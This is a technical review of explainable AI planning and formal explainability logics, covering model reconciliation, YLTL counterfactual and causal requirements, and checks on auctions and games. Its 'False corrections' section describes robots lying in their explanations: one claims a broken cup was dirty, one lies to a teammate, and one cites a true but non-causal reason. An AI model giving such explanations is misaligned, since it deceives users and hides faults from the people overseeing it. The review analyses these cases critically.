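In the second experiment, 27 participants played the role of the user. They saw an outdated map and a robot's plan, and had to judge whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Participants who asked for explanations usually answered correctly, and most of them found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

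This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct answer after a complete explanation was always "optimal", so a participant who simply believed the robot would have scored well. The incomplete explanations provide a better test. On several maps they showed only that the plan would work, and participants generally answered correctly there too. But the researchers supplied each participant's map, so the experiment did not test whether a robot can find out what a user believes.

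A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by following the plan the user expects. In this experiment, such plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plans. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, even though these plans were optimal on the participants' own maps. The definition assumes that users can work out the best plan in their own model, but this result suggests that they often cannot, or at least do not trust themselves to.

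### When the user's model is a guess

Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 method assumes that the user's model is known, but real robots have to estimate it. If the delivery robot's estimate wrongly includes the blocked corridor, the robot will classify its plan as needing no explanation.

Monotonic explanations offer some protection when the robot is wrong about what the user knows. Suppose she already knows that the storeroom door is unlocked, but the robot thinks she doesn't. The minimally complete explanation fails because she now expects the 10-step route, but the monotonic explanation works because it remains valid whichever of the other true facts she knows. It does not help if she has a false belief that the robot did not anticipate, such as that there is a lift.

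Other researchers use the user's question to identify where she and the robot disagree. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a contrastive question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the user asks "Why not the corridor?", the planner looks for a plan that uses the corridor and finds none. The robot does not need to guess the user's whole map, but the user has to know which alternative to ask about.

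Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a language model to infer the disagreement from a question in ordinary English. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why it cannot grasp a cup, the software checks several possible reasons:

- The robot does not know this kind of object.
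- It knows the object but cannot see one in the room.
- Nobody has trained it to perform the action.
- The action has an unmet precondition.
- There is no disagreement, because the robot can in fact perform the action.

This drops the requirement that a plan look optimal, and it covers failures as well as surprising plans. It also lets the user correct the robot. If the robot says it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software changes the robot's stored belief. Such corrections help when a sensor is wrong, but they can also introduce the user's mistakes. A user with an old map could tell the delivery robot that the corridor is clear, so the robot should check such claims before acting on them when it can.

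### False corrections

A false correction can make a plan look optimal, just as a true one can. If the corridor were clear and the robot took the long route because of a software fault, "the corridor is blocked" would still satisfy the user. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives the example of a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and says that the old cup was dirty.

The 2017 definition rules out such lies by requiring every change to agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner without this requirement could deceive people. Their definition also requires the plan to be optimal in the robot's own model, so a route made wasteful by a fault has no explanation. The robot therefore can't invent an excuse, but an investigator would need another kind of explanation to find the fault.

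Designers may be tempted to relax the rule that explanations must be true, because a lie can be shorter than the truth. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to imagine searching a building after an earthquake. In the scenario, a roundabout route puzzles a teammate. The true explanation has to list several blocked places, but falsely saying that one particular door is blocked would explain the route in a single message.

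Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, and about 60% approved when the teammate being lied to was a robot. Approval disappeared when they learned that the teammate would probably find out, unless the teammate was a robot. Participants either told the lie themselves or judged a robot that told it to a human. None imagined being the person deceived, so the study provides little evidence that users would accept such lies.

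A true correction can also mislead the user. There can be more than one minimal explanation, as with sufficient inputs, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that users value equivalent explanations differently. Suppose the corridor is blocked and also off limits to the robot because it damaged a wall there last week. Either fact alone makes the 12-step route optimal, so the robot could mention only the blockage and not tell the user about the damage.

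Model reconciliation also does not require a correction to describe how the robot arrived at its plan. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's participants strongly supported giving a simpler, accurate description of the building even though the searcher had not used it in planning, and only 15% opposed this when the teammate was human. But how the robot arrived at its plan can matter to an investigator. A robot that takes the 12-step route every day, whether or not the corridor is clear, can truthfully report today's blockage and meet both conditions of the definition, even though the blockage did not cause its choice of route. To detect this, the investigator would have to clear the corridor in the robot's model and see whether the route changes.

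## When does an observer know why something happened?

Most of the definitions so far judge individual explanations. Finkbeiner and Siber (*Acta Informatica*, October 2025) start from the outcome instead. Their basic requirement is that whenever the outcome occurs, on any run of the system, the observer knows of a change that might have prevented it. She can learn this from a message, a display or just from watching.

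The requirement combines "always", "knows" and "if things had been different", each of which has its own branch of logic. Finkbeiner and Siber join the three in a language called YLTL ("whY Linear-time Temporal Logic"). They judge their formulas by whether the formulas separate systems that intuitively seem explainable from those that do not.

### What the observer knows

The knowledge operator K_a formalizes the earlier idea that an observer knows whatever is true on every run she cannot tell apart from the actual one. Ω(a) is the set of facts that agent a can observe.

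- K_a φ is true at step i of a run π if φ is true at step i of every run π′ that agrees with π on the facts in Ω(a) at each of the steps 0 to i.

The operator predates its use for explainability. *Realizing ω-regular Hyperproperties* defines it the same way and treats an agent simply as the set of facts it can observe.

Anything an agent knows in this sense is true, because π is one of the runs compared. So a false statement about the scenery cannot let a driver know why her car left the freeway.

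The comparison covers the whole past, a property logicians call perfect recall. Suppose the accident symbol appears at step 2 and disappears at step 3. At step 10 the driver still knows that a message had arrived by step 2, because any run that matches her observations up to step 10 also matches them up to step 2. The comparison is also synchronous: it always uses the same step on both runs, so the driver knows how many steps have passed even if she has seen nothing happen.

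These assumptions make a designer's job easier than it should be. A symbol that flashes for one step counts as much as one that stays on the screen. If the model includes the contents of the message log among the facts the driver observes, she counts as knowing everything that follows from the log, whether or not she can read it. The model should include only the facts the driver would take in.

### Building the requirement

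Finkbeiner and Siber's main example is a hiring system with two agents. In each round, a recruiter chooses a preferred job (accounting, sales or IT) and a preferred gender. At the same time, an applicant chooses a job and gender to apply with. The applicant gets an offer if both match. The rounds go on forever, so "the applicant" stands for a stream of different people, which is why the gender can change from round to round.

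In both versions, the applicant sees the application and the result. In the explainable version, the applicant also sees the recruiter's preference, but only after applying. This doesn't help the applicant get a job, because the recruiter can choose a new preference in every round, so no strategy guarantees an offer in either version. As with the blind and public auctions, the versions differ only in what the applicant finds out.

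The requirement for this system has five parts:

1. The explanandum is ¬offer, meaning that there is no offer in this round.
2. The explanans is a counterfactual, (α ∧ β) ◇→ offer. It means that if the application had had attributes α and β, there might have been an offer.
3. The applicant has to know this counterfactual, so K_a goes in front of it.
4. Any suitable pair of attributes will do, so the formula joins the statements for all pairs with "or", written ⋁.
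5. All this must hold in every round, so "always" goes in front of the whole formula.

The result is a requirement that Finkbeiner and Siber call Internal Counterfactual Explainability, or ICE:

- always (¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer)), where α and β range over the applicant's attributes and their negations.

"Internal" means the change concerns only the applicant's own choices. To evaluate the counterfactual, one checks whether at least one of the closest runs on which α and β hold includes an offer. Closeness depends on which changes a run makes, as it does for temporal causes, but here the changes can concern either agent's attributes at any step.

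A material conditional (p → q) could not replace the counterfactual, because it is true whenever p is false. Someone who applied for IT knows that she did not apply for sales, so K_a(sales → offer) is true for her whatever the recruiter wanted.

### One rejection in two systems

Suppose that in the first round a woman applies for IT, while the recruiter wants a woman for sales. The system starts in an empty state at step 0, so this round is at step 1, the second position of the run. Finkbeiner and Siber begin their check at step 1. Applied literally, the formula fails at step 0, because no run has an offer yet and so no change could have produced one. A practical version would cover only steps at which somebody has applied.

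The applicant sees that she did not get the offer. If the recruiter's preference is hidden, she cannot tell the actual run from four others:

| Recruiter's preference | What the applicant would have had to change |
|---|---|
| woman for sales (actual) | job to sales |
| woman for accounting | job to accounting |
| man for IT | gender |
| man for sales | job to sales, and gender |
| man for accounting | job to accounting, and gender |

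ICE requires a single pair of attributes that works on all five runs. "Sales and female" works on the actual run but fails if the recruiter wanted a woman for accounting, because the closest run with a woman applying for sales still has no offer. Every other pair fails on at least one of the five runs, so the system violates ICE. If the applicant can see the preference, only the first row remains. She then knows that applying for sales would have got her the offer, and the system satisfies ICE.

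The word "might" matters in a simpler system where the recruiter considers only the job and keeps the preference hidden. An applicant rejected for IT would know that they might have got an offer if they had not applied for IT. ICE allows negated attributes, so this knowledge is enough, even though the applicant does not know whether they should have chosen accounting or sales.

Replacing "might" with "would" seems to solve this if "would" is defined carefully. The accounting run and the sales run each contain a change that the other does not, so neither is closer. Lewis's original definition of "would" assumes that any two runs can be compared. If one applies it here anyway, the sales run alone makes "without applying for IT, I would have got the offer" true. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore add a stricter operator, Universal Would, under which the accounting run also counts and the statement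 is false.

However, a "would" statement is automatically true when its condition is impossible. So in a system that allows one job per application, "If I had applied for both sales and accounting, I would have got the offer" would count as an explanation. "Might" excludes this case because a "might" statement is true only if its condition holds on at least one run. Requiring both operators would avoid both problems.

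### Knowing which change, or only that there was one

In the hidden version, the applicant does know something. For each of the five possible preferences, some other application would have succeeded. She therefore knows that she could have got the offer by applying differently, but not how. Finkbeiner and Siber want to capture this with Weak Counterfactual Explainability, which they print as follows:

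- always (¬offer → K_a((⋁ (α ∧ β)) ◇→ offer))

This formula doesn't express what they intend. The "or" is now inside the condition of the counterfactual, which becomes "if the application had had some pair of attributes". Every application has some pair of attributes, including the one that failed, so the closest run on which the condition holds is the actual run, which has no offer. The formula is therefore false after every rejection, even when the applicant can see exactly what the recruiter wanted. As printed, it also contradicts Finkbeiner and Siber's result that every system that meets ICE meets the weak requirement. The copy of the journal article on Finkbeiner's research group's website has the same formula.

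Their description makes the intended formula fairly clear. The "or" belongs outside each counterfactual but inside the knowledge operator:

- always (¬offer → K_a ⋁ ((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

ICE requires a single change that works on every run the applicant considers possible. The corrected weak requirement only requires that each of those runs has some change that works, and the change can differ between runs. ICE therefore implies the weak requirement. The reverse is false because the hidden version of the hiring system meets the weak requirement but not ICE.

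The weak requirement is easy for this system to meet. Every possible preference has a matching application, so the applicant can work out that a different application would have succeeded even if the company tells her nothing about the decision. Meeting the requirement is more informative in systems where the person's own choices sometimes make no difference, because a rejected applicant would at least learn that they could have done something to change the outcome.

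### Changes that are up to somebody else

Suppose the recruiter's preference is visible, but applicants cannot obtain the qualifications for accounting. When the recruiter wants an accountant, no application can succeed, and the system violates ICE. A woman who applied for IT can still see why she was rejected, because she would have got the offer if the recruiter had wanted somebody for IT.

Finkbeiner and Siber allow such answers in General Counterfactual Explainability. The formula is the same as for ICE, except that α and β can also be attributes of the recruiter's preference. Any system that satisfies ICE also satisfies this requirement, because every pair of α and β that ICE allows is still available. The reverse is false, since the system without accounting qualifications satisfies General Counterfactual Explainability but not ICE.

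But the general requirement turns out to be very easy to meet. Go back to the system in which the preference is hidden. The woman who applied for IT knows that if the recruiter had wanted a woman for IT, she would have got the offer. This is true on all five runs, so it counts as an explanation. Every rejected applicant knows a statement of this kind, and the "unexplainable" system therefore meets the general requirement. (The printed list of attributes leaves out IT, but the paper's own example uses it, so I take the omission to be a slip.)

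A minimality condition can repair this. Finkbeiner and Siber show how to require that neither α nor β would have been enough alone. If the formula also allows single attributes, the hidden version then correctly fails. The woman who applied for IT doesn't know whether the recruiter's preferred job, preferred gender or both would have had to be different, so no minimal change is the same on all five runs. If the preference is visible, she can tell which would have had to be different.

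| Requirement | Preference visible | Preference hidden | Preference visible, no accounting qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (ICE) | met | not met | not met |
| Weak, as corrected | met | met | not met |
| General | met | met | met |
| General, with minimal changes | met | not met | met |

Finkbeiner and Siber expect that combinations of counterfactuals like these can express any explanation an agent might want. They may be right, but the table suggests that before relying on a requirement, an engineer should test it on a system that ought to fail it.

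### Changes that the applicant cannot make

The explanation "You would have got the job if you had been a man" meets ICE when the recruiter wanted a man for the same job. The model treats gender as a choice like any other, but for a real applicant this explanation is not actionable, meaning it depends on something outside their control.

YLTL gives each agent its own similarity relation. The applicant's relation can exclude all runs in which the applicant's gender differs from the actual one. There are then no runs on which to evaluate a counterfactual about a different gender, so it cannot serve as an explanation. The recruiter can keep the original relation and still consider such runs.

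This makes ICE harder to meet. Even when the preference is visible, the system now violates ICE, because on some runs the recruiter wanted the other gender and no change of job would have helped. The recruiter, who sees the same facts, still knows which application would have succeeded. Finkbeiner and Siber call this second condition External Counterfactual Explainability. It has the same form as ICE and still uses the applicant's attributes, but with the recruiter's knowledge and similarity relation.

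The restriction can also help an auditor find discrimination through failed checks, because in this model the runs that violate the restricted requirement are those on which the applicant's gender did not match the preference. But somebody who wants to challenge a rejection in court needs to know that gender decided it, whether or not they can change their gender. A company that reported only actionable explanations could withhold that fact, so the restricted requirement should not be the only one.

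### When no list of causes is long enough

The hiring formulas can list every pair of attributes because there are only a few and only the current round matters. In other systems, the cause can lie any number of steps in the past, as when a car leaves the freeway because of an earlier message. In Finkbeiner and colleagues' auction, each extra step before a loss can add another missed chance to bid. No finite formula can list all of these causes one by one.

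Their logic YLTL², presented in November 2025, avoids the list. A temporal cause is a set of action sequences, so a formula can begin "there is a set X" and leave open which set it is. The set can then be different at every step of every run. Quantifying over sets of runs, as opposed to single runs, is called second-order, hence the 2 in the name. With X ⇝ ψ meaning that X is the temporal cause of the outcome ψ, the requirement becomes:

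- always (ψ → ∃X K_a(X ⇝ ψ))

The formula puts ∃X before K_a, so the same set must be the cause on every run that the observer cannot tell apart from the actual one. If K_a came first, each of these runs could have its own cause, and every system would satisfy the formula, because the definition assigns exactly one cause, possibly the empty set, to each outcome at each step of a run. An observer therefore knows why something happened if her observations distinguish any two runs with different causes.

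Finkbeiner and colleagues define three requirements, which differ only in whose actions the cause can include:

| Requirement | Actions the cause can include |
|---|---|
| Internal Causal Explainability | the observer's own |
| External Causal Explainability | those of all other agents |
| Full Causal Explainability | everyone's |

The first two have the same initials as the earlier counterfactual requirements, ICE and ECE, but are not equivalent to them.

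The navigation system shows how demanding the external requirement is. Causes can only consist of actions, so the model has to treat the traffic service and the map provider as agents. Suppose both an accident message and a faulty closure can occur on the same drive, always at the same step before the exit. Run D, with both, joins the earlier runs A and B:

| Run | Cause of the detour | Plain map | Map with accident symbols | Map with accident and closure symbols |
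|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the message | detour | detour, accident | detour, accident |
| B | the faulty closure | detour | detour | detour, closure |
| D | the message or the faulty closure | detour | detour, accident | detour, accident, closure |

With accident symbols alone, the driver cannot tell A from D. She knows that a message arrived, but not whether the car would have taken the detour without it. The map therefore fails the external requirement unless it also marks closures. An investigator may well need to know about such backup causes, though many drivers would probably be satisfied with the accident symbol.

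The internal requirement has the opposite weakness when the driver has no actions that could affect the route. The cause in terms of her actions is then the same on every run with a detour, namely that nothing she did made a difference. She can see the detour, so even the plain map meets the internal requirement, although she has no idea why the car left the freeway. By contrast, a system fails the counterfactual version of ICE whenever the observer could not have changed the outcome. The external requirement is the relevant one for a passenger.

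### How the three requirements are related

A variant of rock paper scissors shows the difference between the internal requirement and the external one. Each player sees only their own move and whether the round was a draw or a loss. In the standard game, a player who loses with rock knows that the opponent played paper and that scissors would have won. The standard game meets all three requirements even though the opponent's move is hidden.

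The variant adds a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock now doesn't know whether the opponent played paper or the well. Scissors would have beaten paper, and paper would have beaten the well, so the game no longer meets the internal requirement. It still meets the external one, because the player knows which of the opponent's moves their own move would have beaten. One version of the auction meets the internal requirement but not the external one, so neither requirement implies the other.

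The full requirement implies both. Suppose the full cause is the same set X on every run the observer considers possible. On each run, the internal cause consists of the sequences in X in which the other agents act as they actually did. The other agents may act differently across these runs, but whenever a sequence belongs to a cause, so does every sequence that makes only some of its changes. Undoing the changes to the other agents' actions while keeping the changes to the observer's own therefore gives another sequence in X. So the same changes to her own actions belong to the internal cause on all of these runs. The argument for the external cause is the same with the roles reversed.

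An observer can meet the internal and external requirements separately without meeting the full requirement, because some outcomes depend on a combination of actions. For example, suppose a room is lit only if the master switch is on and exactly one of two hallway switches is up. The observer has left the master switch off. She can see that the hallway switches are in the same position, but not whether they are up or down.

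She knows that turning on the master switch alone would not have lit the room, and that nobody in the hallway could have lit it while the master switch was off. So on this occasion she knows both the internal and the external cause of the darkness. But lighting the room would have required turning on the master switch and either raising one hallway switch or lowering one. She doesn't know which, so she doesn't know the full cause.

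### Knowing the cause without knowing the outcome

None of the three formulas explicitly requires the observer to know that the outcome occurred. Finkbeiner and colleagues left this out on purpose, because it usually follows from knowing the cause. They call a system deterministic if its state and everyone's actions determine the next step. In such a system, an observer who knows the cause of an outcome that has occurred also knows that the outcome has occurred.

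An observer who knows the cause of an outcome also knows that the outcome occurred. The outcome occurred on the actual run, and in a deterministic system the same actions always produce it, so the cause contains at least the actual sequence of actions. Because the observer knows the cause, it is the same non-empty set on every run she considers possible. If the outcome were missing from one of those runs, its cause there would be empty, because that run would lack the outcome even with no actions changed. The outcome therefore occurs on all of them, which means that she knows it occurred.

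This argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a car chooses at random between a side road and an equally fast route. The same actions can lead to either one, so the cause of taking the side road is the empty set, even on runs where the car takes the other route. A passenger who cannot see the road therefore counts as knowing the cause without knowing which route the car took. For a passenger who can see the road, the empty set can sensibly be read as meaning that no action in the model determined the route.

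Finkbeiner and colleagues suggest treating chance as an additional agent whose actions are coin flips. This makes the system deterministic, and the engineer can decide whether a flip may be part of a cause. If it may, an explainable car must also give the passenger enough information about how the coin landed.

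## Can software verify that a system is explainable, and at what cost?

Software can automatically check the requirements from the last section if the system has a finite model. Finkbeiner and Siber give an algorithm for their counterfactual requirements but no tool. Finkbeiner and colleagues give an algorithm for their causal requirements, and they built a prototype and tested it on the Dutch auction and two games. Both algorithms translate the requirement into another logic that computers can already handle.

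### Translating the requirements

The first translation uses first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "for every" and "there is". Each variable stands for a point, meaning one step of one run. The basic statements are that a certain fact is true at x, that x comes before y on the same run, and that x and y are at the same step, possibly on different runs. The last kind makes it possible to line up two runs and compare what an observer saw. For example, "the driver knows that a message has arrived" is true at a point x under this condition:

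- For every point y at the same step as x, if the two runs agree at every step so far on the facts the driver observes, then a message arrived at y or earlier on y's run.

The translation into first-order logic turns counterfactuals into statements about which runs are closest to the actual one, and it lengthens the formula by only a constant factor. A richer logic, HyperQPTL, can express everything in this first-order logic and has a model-checking algorithm. Model checking is therefore decidable, meaning a program can always finish with the right answer.

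The causal requirements are harder because they contain "there is a set X", where X is a set of action sequences. There are infinitely many such sets, and model checking is undecidable for logics that quantify over sets of runs without restriction. Finkbeiner and colleagues avoid the search by using the fact that an outcome has exactly one cause at each step of each run. The program only has to check whether the causes on all the runs an observer cannot tell apart are the same set. Sets are the same if they have the same members, so the requirement becomes:

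- Every action sequence belongs to the cause on all of these runs or on none of them.

This condition refers to sequences one at a time, and a decidable temporal logic called QPTL can express it. A single sequence shows that the condition fails in the earlier run of the blind auction, where Bidder 1 bid at the third step and Bidder 2 won with a bid at the second. In this sequence, Bidder 1 bids at the second step instead. The sequence does not belong to the cause of the loss, because Bidder 1 might have won the tie-break. But if Bidder 2 had bid at the first step, Bidder 1 would have lost with this sequence too, so it would belong to the cause. The condition fails because Bidder 1 cannot tell these two runs apart.

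Finkbeiner and colleagues first claimed that this method works for their whole logic, but later found that "or" can make it fail. In their counterexample, slightly simplified, an agent does both a and b at the first step of a run. The formula requires one set X to be the cause of "a or b" and also to be either the cause of a or the cause of b.

| Actions at the first step | In the cause of "a or b"? | In the cause of a? | In the cause of b? |
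|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | yes | yes | yes |
| only a | yes | yes | no |
| only b | yes | no | yes |
| neither | no | no | no |

The formula is false, because the first cause differs from both of the others. But the translation checks one row at a time, and in every row the first answer matches at least one of the other two, so the program would wrongly accept the formula. The corrected algorithm therefore allows "or" and "not" after "there is a set X" only inside the description of the outcome. The internal, external and full requirements all meet this restriction.

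### What the complexity results mean in practice

In general, both algorithms have non-elementary complexity, which means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the computation needed for every formula. Deeper nesting in a formula can always add another exponential. Starting from 5, applying 2ⁿ once gives 32, twice gives about 4 billion, and three times gives a number with more than a billion digits. A requirement that one agent know what a second agent knows about a third could therefore be infeasible to check even for a small system.

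The three causal requirements contain very little nesting. According to Finkbeiner and colleagues, the complexity of checking them is exponential in the length of the formula for the outcome but polynomial in the size of the system. An engineer should therefore keep the outcome simple, such as "the car leaves the freeway", and can use a larger model. However, their general bound is on memory, and polynomial memory does not guarantee polynomial running time. System size also counts states and transitions, so state explosion is still a problem.

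Verification can also take more memory when requirements refer to the past. In *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) study requirements such as "whenever a fault occurs, the operator knows within D steps that there has been a fault". If no agent reasons about another's knowledge and formulas refer only to the present and future, polynomial memory is enough. With past operators such as "once", the worst case needs exponential memory, even with one agent and one knowledge operator. The checker must track every state the system might be in and what might have happened on the way there. The exact complexity of Finkbeiner and Siber's logic is still open.

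Checking that an observer knows the cause can take much less computation than writing the cause down. In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) represent causes as automata, which are state machines that recognise sets of sequences. They prove that in the worst case the automaton's size is exponential in the size of the system and doubly exponential in the size of the effect. The explainability check only compares causes, so it does not have to build this automaton. A car may therefore pass the check even though nobody has a practical way to compute the explanation that its driver supposedly knows.

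Sufficient reasons are easier to handle in some respects. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe show that checking whether a given property of the inputs guarantees an effect is about as hard as ordinary model checking, but constructing the weakest such property takes time exponential in the size of the effect. On seven small benchmarks, their prototype checked candidate reasons in about 0.4 seconds each, while a tool for actual causes took between 0.5 and 20 seconds. The two tools solve different problems, so these times are no reason to prefer one definition.

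### Three versions of the auction

Besides the blind and public auctions, Finkbeiner and colleagues tested an explaining version. It hides rivals' bids, like the blind version, but sends everyone a signal when the first bid arrives, without identifying the bidder. A losing bidder can work out from the signal how early they would have had to bid.

The prototype checked the three causal requirements for Bidder 1's loss, as well as a privacy requirement, "always ¬K₁(Bidder 2 bids)", where K₁ means "Bidder 1 knows that". The table gives the verdicts and the running times in seconds on a laptop-class processor.

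| Version | Bidders | Internal | External | Full | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 2 | fails, 0.85 | fails, 0.88 | fails, 0.96 | holds, 0.25 |
| Blind | 3 | fails, 1.57 | fails, 1.77 | fails, 1.73 | holds, 0.27 |
| Blind | 4 | fails, 3.42 | fails, 3.68 | fails, 3.61 | holds, 0.27 |
| Blind | 5 | fails, 7.85 | fails, 9.45 | fails, 10.3 | holds, 0.22 |
| Public | 2 | holds, 0.78 | holds, 0.87 | holds, 0.81 | fails, 0.30 |
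| Public | 3 | holds, 1.47 | holds, 1.80 | holds, 1.63 | fails, 0.30 |
| Public | 4 | holds, 3.19 | holds, 3.73 | holds, 3.48 | fails, 0.50 |
| Public | 5 | holds, 7.24 | holds, 9.52 | holds, 10.3 | fails, 1.21 |
| Explaining | 2 | holds, 0.86 | fails, 1.02 | fails, 1.02 | fails, 0.24 |
| Explaining | 3 | holds, 1.39 | fails, 1.89 | fails, 1.82 | holds, 0.25 |
| Explaining | 4 | holds, 3.40 | fails, 3.82 | fails, 4.03 | holds, 0.29 |
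| Explaining | 5 | holds, 8.03 | fails, 9.92 | fails, 10.4 | holds, 0.29 |

The explainability checks take roughly twice as long with each extra bidder, because the model grows exponentially. If that rate held, the internal check of a blind auction with twenty bidders would take about three days.

The explaining version fails the external requirement because it hides later bids. Suppose Bidder 2 bids first and Bidder 3 bids one step later, still ahead of Bidder 1. Bidder 1 would then have lost even without Bidder 2's bid, but the signal does not show this.

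With two bidders, the version of the auction that gives explanations also fails the privacy requirement. If Bidder 1 hears the signal without having bid, the bid must have come from Bidder 2. With three or more bidders, the bid could have come from someone else, so the auction can explain Bidder 1's loss and still protect Bidder 2's privacy.

But this privacy requirement covers only what Bidder 1 knows about the current step. Suppose Bidder 1 bids in a blind auction with two bidders and loses. When the auction closes, Bidder 1 can work out that Bidder 2 must have bid earlier or at the same step, yet privacy still holds in the table. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses a stricter formula for such secrets, "always ¬K once secret", which also forbids the observer from finding out afterwards. The blind auction with two bidders would fail it. With three or more bidders, both the blind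 and the explaining version would meet it, since another rival could have made all of Bidder 2's bids.

The formula also allows Bidder 1 to know that Bidder 2 is not bidding. In the explaining version, silence at the start of an open auction means nobody has bid yet. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe the requirement as hiding whether Bidder 2 bids, but that would need a second formula to cover this case.

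The internal requirement has a gap too. Suppose Bidders 1 and 2 both make the first bid at the second step, and Bidder 2 wins the tie-break. The same bids could have produced the opposite result, so the cause of Bidder 1's loss is the empty set. Bidder 1 would have won for certain by bidding alone at the first step, but the empty set does not contain that information. Yet Finkbeiner and colleagues take the empty set to mean that Bidder 1's actions were already optimal and the loss was due to chance. Treating the tie-break as the action of an extra agent, as they suggest elsewhere, would avoid the problem.

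### When explaining means revealing

The prototype checked whether a player can explain a loss in Rock Paper Scissors. The privacy requirement is that, unless the round is a draw, Player 1 does not know that the opponent played rock.

| Game | Internal | External | Full | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | holds, 0.49 s | holds, 0.53 s | holds, 0.55 s | fails, 0.24 s |
| With the well | fails, 1.02 s | holds, 0.93 s | fails, 1.08 s | holds, 0.29 s |

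A player who loses with scissors in standard rock-paper-scissors knows that the opponent played rock. If the well is added as a fourth move, the opponent could have played rock or well. This uncertainty keeps the opponent's move private, but it can also leave the loser unsure which move would have won.

The third experiment used a cooperative version of Matching Pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails and everyone wins if all the coins match. Players see only their own coin and the result. The game meets all three requirements with two players but none with more, because a losing player then does not know whether changing their own coin would have helped. Finkbeiner and colleagues then added a blame signal, which a player receives if their coin was the only one that did not match. With this signal, the game meets the internal requirement for any number of players. They tested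 up to 12 players, which gives a model with 4,096 transitions, and the time for the explainability checks grew polynomially with model size.

The blame signal violates the requirement that Player 1 not learn Player 2's coin from a lost round, and no better signal could avoid this. Suppose Player 1 shows tails and everyone else shows heads. To know the internal cause of the loss, Player 1 has to know that changing their own coin would have won the round, and this is true only if all the other coins show heads. So in this game, any design that meets the internal requirement breaks the privacy requirement. The auction with three or more bidders differs because a suitable signal exists.

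### Finding a design that passes

Finkbeiner and colleagues leave to future work a repair algorithm that would add the smallest set of observations needed to make a system explainable without sacrificing privacy. More observations can only help an observer rule out runs, so if a set of observations makes the cause known or reveals a secret, every set that contains it does too. The algorithm could therefore skip those larger sets.

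Before searching, an engineer would want to know whether the requirements are compatible. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) describes how satisfiability checks can find information-flow requirements that conflict with what a system is supposed to do. Finkbeiner and colleagues hope to develop such checks for their logic, which might reveal general rules about when explanations and privacy conflict.

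A system can also be monitored while it runs if its full model is too large to check. Bollig's monitors report "true" or "false" once the observations settle a question, and "unknown" until then. However, a monitor that only records runs cannot in general decide whether a system is explainable. That would require ruling out any other run that looks the same to the observer but has a different cause, and such a run may not have happened yet. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) states more generally that requirements mixing "for every run" with "there is a run" usually cannot be monitored without further knowledge of the system. Bollig analyses a model in advance and uses the results to build the monitor.

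Engineers can also prepare explanations during development. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) starts from scenarios of the form "Given a situation, When something happens, Then this is the result". Development teams already turn such scenarios into automatic tests, and the method rewrites them as answers to "why" questions. Its case study explains exceptions in a processor. The method works with an incomplete specification, but it can explain only behaviour written down as a scenario. The tests matter because a scenario describes what the system should do, which may differ from what the software does.

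### What the verdict assumes

The algorithms require a finite model with discrete steps. An engineer therefore has to simplify a car's continuously changing speed and position, and build a finite model of any controller that contains a neural network. If events can occur at any real-valued time, the problem can become unsolvable. Bollig and colleagues note that even checking whether a secret stays hidden is undecidable in that setting. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (2026) covers continuous states and imprecise observations, but for properties such as keeping a secret state hidden, not for knowledge of causes.

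The checker also takes the engineer's list of what each agent can observe as given. If Bidder 1's list includes the signal, the explaining auction passes even if the loudspeaker is broken. A privacy check can pass wrongly if the list is incomplete, for example if it omits that bidders in the same room might see each other raise their hands.

Finally, the check assumes that observers have perfect memory and reasoning. In the explaining auction, a real bidder would have to remember when the signal came and work out what it meant for their own bid. A system that fails the check gives its users too little information even if they remember and reason perfectly. Only a test with users can establish whether they actually work out the explanation when a system passes.

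## Where do the definitions disagree about the same event?

A warehouse cart brakes at any step when its obstacle sensor fires (L) or an operator presses stop (O). Both happen at the same step, the cart brakes, and a bystander wants to know why.

The cart is an invented example, and the results below come from applying each definition to it by hand. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, in which lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, and either alone would have started the fire. His results for the fire also apply to the cart.

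### Which event was the cause?

The sensor and the operator's press would each have stopped the cart without the other, so neither event passes the but-for test, although the cart would have kept going if neither had happened.

The sensor input and the operator input each guarantee braking on their own, so {L} and {O} are both abductive explanations. But the cart's choice changes only if both inputs change, so {L, O} is the only contrastive example. This fits the hitting-set rule that Bassan and colleagues use, because {L} and {O} are the smallest sets that overlap with {L, O}, and {L, O} is the smallest set that overlaps with both {L} and {O}.

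L alone is a cause under the 2005 version of actual cause but not under the 2015 version. The 2005 version lets us suppose that nobody pressed stop, in which case the sensor makes the difference. The 2015 version only lets us hold facts fixed as they actually were, and the operator did press stop, so L and O together are a cause.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes A as an actual cause of B if A passes the but-for test given some appropriate further condition C. Under both versions, the sensor passes the test given that nobody pressed stop. The versions differ on whether that condition is appropriate when somebody actually did press it.

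The dispute is partly about words. According to *Modifications of the Miller definition*, Halpern suggests calling an actual cause in the 2015 sense a complete cause, and each part of it a cause. The sensor is then a cause under both versions. But the 2015 version still has the advantage of distinguishing this cart from one that brakes only when it gets both signals. In the second cart, each event is a cause by itself under every version.

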